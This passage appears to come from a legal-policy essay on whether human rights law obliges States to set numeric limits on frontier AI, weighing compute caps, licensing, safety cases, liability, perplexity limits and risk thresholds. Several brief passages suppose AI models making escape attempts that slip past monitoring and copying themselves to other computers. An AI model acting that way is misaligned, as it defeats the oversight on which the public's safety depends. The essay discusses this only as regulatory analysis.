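The argument needs a meaning between these. One candidate test is whether the catastrophe could still easily happen if every developer obeyed the law to the letter. A law that only requires companies to publish safety plans would fail this test, because a developer could publish a plan, follow it, and still lawfully train a system that nobody can control.

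Courts usually learn from an accident that a safety regime was inadequate, and the State then repairs it. The State might not get that chance after an AI catastrophe, which is a decent reason to adopt this test. Yuval Shany, the lead author of General Comment 36, compared intervening too late to "closing the stable door after the horse has bolted".

But no court has used the test, and *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* argues that the Strasbourg Court should construe positive duties narrowly. That argument depends on consistency with past judgments, which the manuscript treats as a weighty but not conclusive reason. The Court departed from its past judgments on standing in the Swiss climate case, and it might do so again for a danger unlike any it has considered. The rest of the argument for a numeric limit is worth examining on the assumption that it would.

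### Licences

Under a licensing system, officials decide whether each training run is safe enough. The system passes the test if, by default, nobody may train a frontier model until the regulator is satisfied. That default and the regulator's competence then protect people, and the statute doesn't need to contain a number. Such a system is a fairly direct counterexample to premise 3.

A defender of the premise can reply that the number is merely hidden. A regulator who approves a run accepts some risk, and small risks add up. Suppose it approves 30 runs a year for 20 years, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one is

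1 − 0.9999^600 ≈ 5.8 percent.

Officials who would never knowingly accept a 6 percent chance of catastrophe would have done so through 600 decisions that each looked reasonable.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Britain's nuclear regulator considers a member of the public's risk of death from any one plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. At one in a million per run, the total risk in the example falls to 0.06 percent. But the British thresholds are for the risk of one person's death, so a regulator licensing something that could kill millions would want much lower ones.

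The reply is right that a careful licensing system tends to end up with a number. But that number is a level of acceptable risk, and it doesn't directly limit how much compute a developer may use. It also need not be binding. Since 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had numerical safety goals, one of which is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. The Commission uses these goals as guidance, and the legal test for a licence is still "adequate protection".

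### Safety cases

A regulator could base its decision on a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), such a case must show that a system is "acceptably safe", a phrase that doesn't specify who decides what is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, stated that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model improves through trial and reward, continues. OpenAI's long-term aim is for this documentation to amount to a full safety case. It doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a reactor, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company had introduced its own safety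 cases and required a safety review before a model moved from isolated training to use by employees, and another before it moved from there to the public.

At present the company itself decides whether the evidence is good enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, management approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI has used this discretion to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

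The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line, and that some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so its grades are not neutral, but Anthropic's February policy change is public.

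A State can take the decision away from developers, as Britain did for offshore oil, but then its regulator has to say what "acceptably safe" means. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause a disaster, and the natural way to judge that is by a test score or a comparison with a smaller model already known to be harmless. If the developer relies on safeguards instead, the regulator needs a failure rate. If a monitoring program catches 99 percent of escape attempts and a model makes 500 during training, about five will succeed. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute made a related complaint about relying on monitoring, that "detection is not prevention".

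OpenAI's doubt about rigour could support either side. Someone who wants a cap can say that regulators should not rely on arguments that even a leading developer cannot yet make properly. An opponent can answer that an unpersuaded regulator should refuse permission, which protects people as well as a cap does.

In practice, a regulator that refused every frontier run would come under heavy pressure to accept a weaker case. A cap has an advantage here because raising it requires a public decision, whereas an overworked official can accept a thin argument without anyone noticing. But publicity may not protect a cap, since Germany and Scotland both relaxed their climate targets openly.

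### Bans in words, and liability

If the law prohibits a kind of AI by describing it, an authority or a court decides whether a system fits the description. Hernandez, in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, points out that the EU AI Act's bans do not stop a company from building a prohibited system internally. A better-drafted ban could cover development too.

A number would probably return when somebody tested the model. Suppose the law bans models that can copy themselves to another computer without help, and a model manages this in 5 percent of trials. In 50 independent attempts it would succeed at least once with probability

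1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92 percent.

The authority therefore has to choose a pass mark, and an ordinary one such as 50 percent would be far too lenient. Parliament could avoid the choice by banning any model that succeeds even once, but whether a model was banned would then depend on how many times the testers tried.

Liability leaves the decision to a court, usually after the harm has occurred. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre would make the creators and operators of highly capable, general and autonomous systems strictly liable, each for all the damage. He would also let judges halt training that endangers the public. Druzin and colleagues argue that a developer who goes ahead knowing it cannot predict what its system will do should bear more responsibility. They concede that the point may be moot if the system ends humanity.

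A developer would also run out of money to pay damages long before that. Suppose an AI disaster kills a million people, and a court values each life at $10 million, which is roughly what American agencies use when they assess regulations. The damages come to $10 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most a tenth of that, so liability gives it too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would help a little by making insurers estimate the probability of disaster before they set a premium, but Anthropic has itself warned that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the worst cases.

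Aguirre accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong tool for preventing large-scale risks, and would add comprehensive regulation. A State that relied on liability alone would struggle to defend itself under the test proposed for premise 2, because it would have given developers almost no rules to follow before the disaster.

So premise 3 is partly right. Most of these approaches still need a number, because somebody has to choose an accepted probability, a failure rate or a pass mark, but the number is seldom a limit on compute.

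### The missing climate panel

The judges in the climate cases could rely on the IPCC for the relation between emissions and warming, and on governments' own agreements for how much warming was too much. Premise 4 needs comparable sources for AI, or a good reason to do without them.

Existing bodies could fill the IPCC's role for AI. The *International AI Safety Report* already reviews the evidence for governments, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. But a panel cannot summarise how risk varies with compute or capability, because nobody has measured it. Bommasani and colleagues refer to "the lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation".

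Developers have offered to supply part of what is missing. In September 2026, OpenAI called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Writing on OpenAI's behalf the same month in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory safety regulation based on capability. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

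Common standards would make it much easier to compare developers' evidence. But a court would probably give them less weight than the IPCC's conclusions, because governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, while this body would belong to the companies whose models it assessed.

The closest political counterpart to the climate commitments is a statement made in Seoul in May 2024, in which twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds at which AI risks would be severe. They hoped to have proposals for the next summit, in Paris, but the declaration from that summit in February 2025 contained none. A claimant could cite the Seoul statement to show that governments think thresholds are possible and useful. However, it contains no range from which a judge could take the lowest figure.

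### OpenAI's proposed measure

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on capability itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for evolving limits on how smart a superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. Altman and Brockman would measure progress mainly by **perplexity**, which indicates how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests.

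To calculate perplexity, a tester takes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing the roll of an eight-sided die. A better model has a lower perplexity, so the limit would set a minimum perplexity.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the values are hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One likely reason is that companies cut text into tokens differently. Suppose the model above reads a passage as ten tokens, so that it gives the whole passage a probability of 8^−10. A rival's model gives the passage exactly the same probability but cuts it into 15 tokens. Its perplexity is

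8^(10/15) = 4.

The second model looks twice as good, although it predicted the text no better. A regulator could fix this by testing every model on the same passage and measuring prediction error per character.

Perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, a harder problem that Pachocki also concedes. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code.

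Altman and Brockman give no figure. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor a model, and they accept that applying the standards will take some judgement. They think society should decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman repeated this on X, where he called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Their company, which has some of the best information about its own models, has therefore suggested a unit but left the number to others, and has not said what part governments should play.

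### A number for risk itself

A State could avoid choosing between compute and perplexity by limiting risk directly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* defines a **risk threshold** as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, expressed as the likelihood and severity of a harm. A regulator can draw this threshold as a line on a chart, showing how often accidents that kill a given number of people may happen. The line falls as the number of deaths rises, so deadlier accidents must be rarer.

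Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, has published one point on such a line. It regards an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likelier than one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for an event that kills all eight billion people is

(1/5,000) × (50 ÷ 8,000,000,000) ≈ 1.25 × 10^−12 a year,

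or about once in 800 billion years.

No developer could show that it met this limit. Druzin and colleagues cite surveys in which some AI researchers give a 10 percent or higher chance of human extinction. Spread evenly over a century, 10 percent is about 0.1 percent a year, or 800 million times the extrapolated limit. Those survey answers are guesses, and the Executive never meant its figure to apply to extinction. But a government that set a much looser limit for AI would have to explain why it accepted a far greater risk per life from a data centre than from a chemical plant.

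The calculation is more manageable for ordinary disasters. California's SB 53 already sets the severity of a catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and lacks only a maximum probability. A legislature could easily add one, such as one in 5,000 a year, but it would then have to estimate the probability for a real model, which nobody can do reliably.

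For this reason *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and base most day-to-day decisions on the capability thresholds. It advises against making a risk threshold the only criterion, and it does not claim that human rights law requires one.

### Precaution and provisional figures

A defender of premise 4 can object that this demands too much proof. Under the precautionary principle, governments should not wait for certainty before they act. In a 2001 trade dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges held that a government may rely in good faith on a qualified and respected scientific opinion that departs from the majority view. A State that adopted a compute cap on the advice of a respectable minority of scientists could probably defend it on the same ground.

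That shows that a State may set a number, but the argument needs to show that it must. Precaution is also a poor guide to which number to set. It favours a limit of 10^24 FLOP over one of 10^27, but the same reasoning favours 10^23 over 10^24, and so on until somebody weighs the drawbacks of a lower limit. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* adds that the Strasbourg Court cannot adopt a strong version of the precautionary principle without contradicting its earlier environmental judgments.

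A better reply is to make the figures provisional. Radiation limits and the 14-day rule for embryos were partly conventional and still worked, and Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". A government could adopt a cap for one year, publish its reasons, and say what evidence would change the cap. To resist pressure to raise it, the law could halve the cap automatically unless Parliament renews it.

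A court could hardly call such a figure arbitrary, so premise 4 is true of a compute cap if "defensible" only means that a government had sensible reasons for its choice. It is not true if a defensible figure must be the minimum that agreed science and governments' own promises require, which is how the Dutch judges could defend 25 percent.

The difficulty with the whole argument is now easier to see. The table takes each kind of limit in turn.

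| What "limit" means | Does a capable framework need it? | Can a State set it and check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on compute | No, if regulators refuse permission by default | Yes, though the figure is largely conventional |
| A limit on test scores | Perhaps, as a pass mark in licensing or a ban | It can set one, but the results are unreliable |
| A maximum acceptable risk | Probably, at least as a guide | It can state one, but nobody can yet measure it reliably |

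Premise 3 is most convincing as a claim about acceptable risk, and premise 4 is most convincing as a claim about compute. A defender could connect them by calculating how much compute keeps the risk acceptable, but that requires knowing how FLOP relates to danger, which scientists have not established. Without that knowledge, the argument does not establish a duty to cap compute.

### The cap as a safe harbour

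Some people who take the danger seriously have the opposite worry, that a cap would protect developers by acting as a **safe harbour**, a rule that shields anyone who meets a stated condition from further liability. If the law forbids training above 10^27 FLOP, a company that used 9 × 10^26 will have a simple argument in court, that it stayed within the limit Parliament chose, even if it left the model easy to steal or ignored a failed safety test.

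Legislators can also create such a shield on purpose. Aguirre would let developers escape strict liability if they made a convincing safety case, and one possible ground is that the system used little compute. That ground is reasonable for a small translation program, but it becomes weaker after several years of better training methods, because a dangerous model may then also need little compute.

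A State that had set a cap could also claim to have done its duty, and might cut the inspectors who look at everything below the cap. The Strasbourg Court would be unlikely to accept this as a complete defence, because it examines the framework as a whole. But a claimant would find it harder to show that a State with a clear, well-enforced limit had been careless.

Careful drafting answers much of the objection. The statute can say that compliance with the cap is no defence to a negligence claim, and can keep a general duty to reduce risk below the cap, as radiation law has traditionally done. The American proposal to drop that duty for radiation shows how vulnerable it can be once a hard limit exists, since the industry can always ask why it should do more than the limit requires. The objection therefore has much less force against a cap that backs up a licensing system than against one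 that stands alone.

### Three readings of the duty

On the most demanding reading, the duty to protect life requires a compute cap. This position is a reconstruction, because Aguirre and the researchers at MIRI defend caps as good policy and do not derive them from human rights law. The position most closely resembles what *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* calls the "reformist" view, that human rights law requires each State to make at least its fair share of emissions cuts, as the Dutch courts held.

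Supporters could argue that States deserve little latitude when the harm is irreversible, and that a cap is one of the few limits a developer can check before training starts. They would still have to show that licensing could not protect people equally well. Their case would be stronger if a State's regulator had approved several training runs from which models then escaped, because a court might reasonably doubt that more case-by-case review was enough.

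A second reading of the duty lets the State choose the means. Druzin and colleagues come close to this reading, because they accept that States have a margin of appreciation and leave the form of regulation for others to examine. *The Limits of Climate Change Litigation* supports similar restraint over climate change but does not discuss AI, so extending it to compute caps is an inference. Of the three readings, this one fits the existing judgments best.

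Its weakness is that it gives a court little help in assessing mediocre regulation. Judges can easily fault a State that has done nothing, as Russia had before the mudslides, but they would struggle to fault one that licensed every frontier training run after a brief, lenient review, because they would have no standard for judging the review inadequate.

The third reading would supply that standard by requiring the State to declare, in measurable terms, how much risk from AI it accepts, and to justify the figure. The State could choose whether to stay within it through a cap, licences or other means. This reading is also a reconstruction, combining the Strasbourg Court's criticism that Switzerland had never set a quantified limit on its national emissions with the proposals for quantitative risk thresholds. Neither source claims that the law already requires this for AI.

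A useful declaration would have to specify the harm, its maximum acceptable probability and the period. It would also have to specify whether the limit applied to each model or to all developers together, since 600 individually acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable total. For instance, a government might declare that it accepts a combined chance of at most 1 in 10,000 per year that AI developers on its territory cause a disaster killing more than 50 people.

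Critics would call this false precision. Officials could choose a convenient figure and commission estimates to match it, much as banks chose models that lowered their risk weights. Two honest experts' estimates might also differ by a factor of a thousand, and a court could not tell which was right.

These are good reasons to doubt that a judge could enforce the figure as strictly as an emissions target, but weaker reasons against publishing it. If the estimates ranged from one in a million to one in a thousand, Parliament would learn that its government did not know whether it was meeting its own standard. Italy could not rely on scientific uncertainty when it had failed to investigate its polluted land. By the same reasoning, a State would find it hard to justify continuing to approve larger models without trying to narrow that range.
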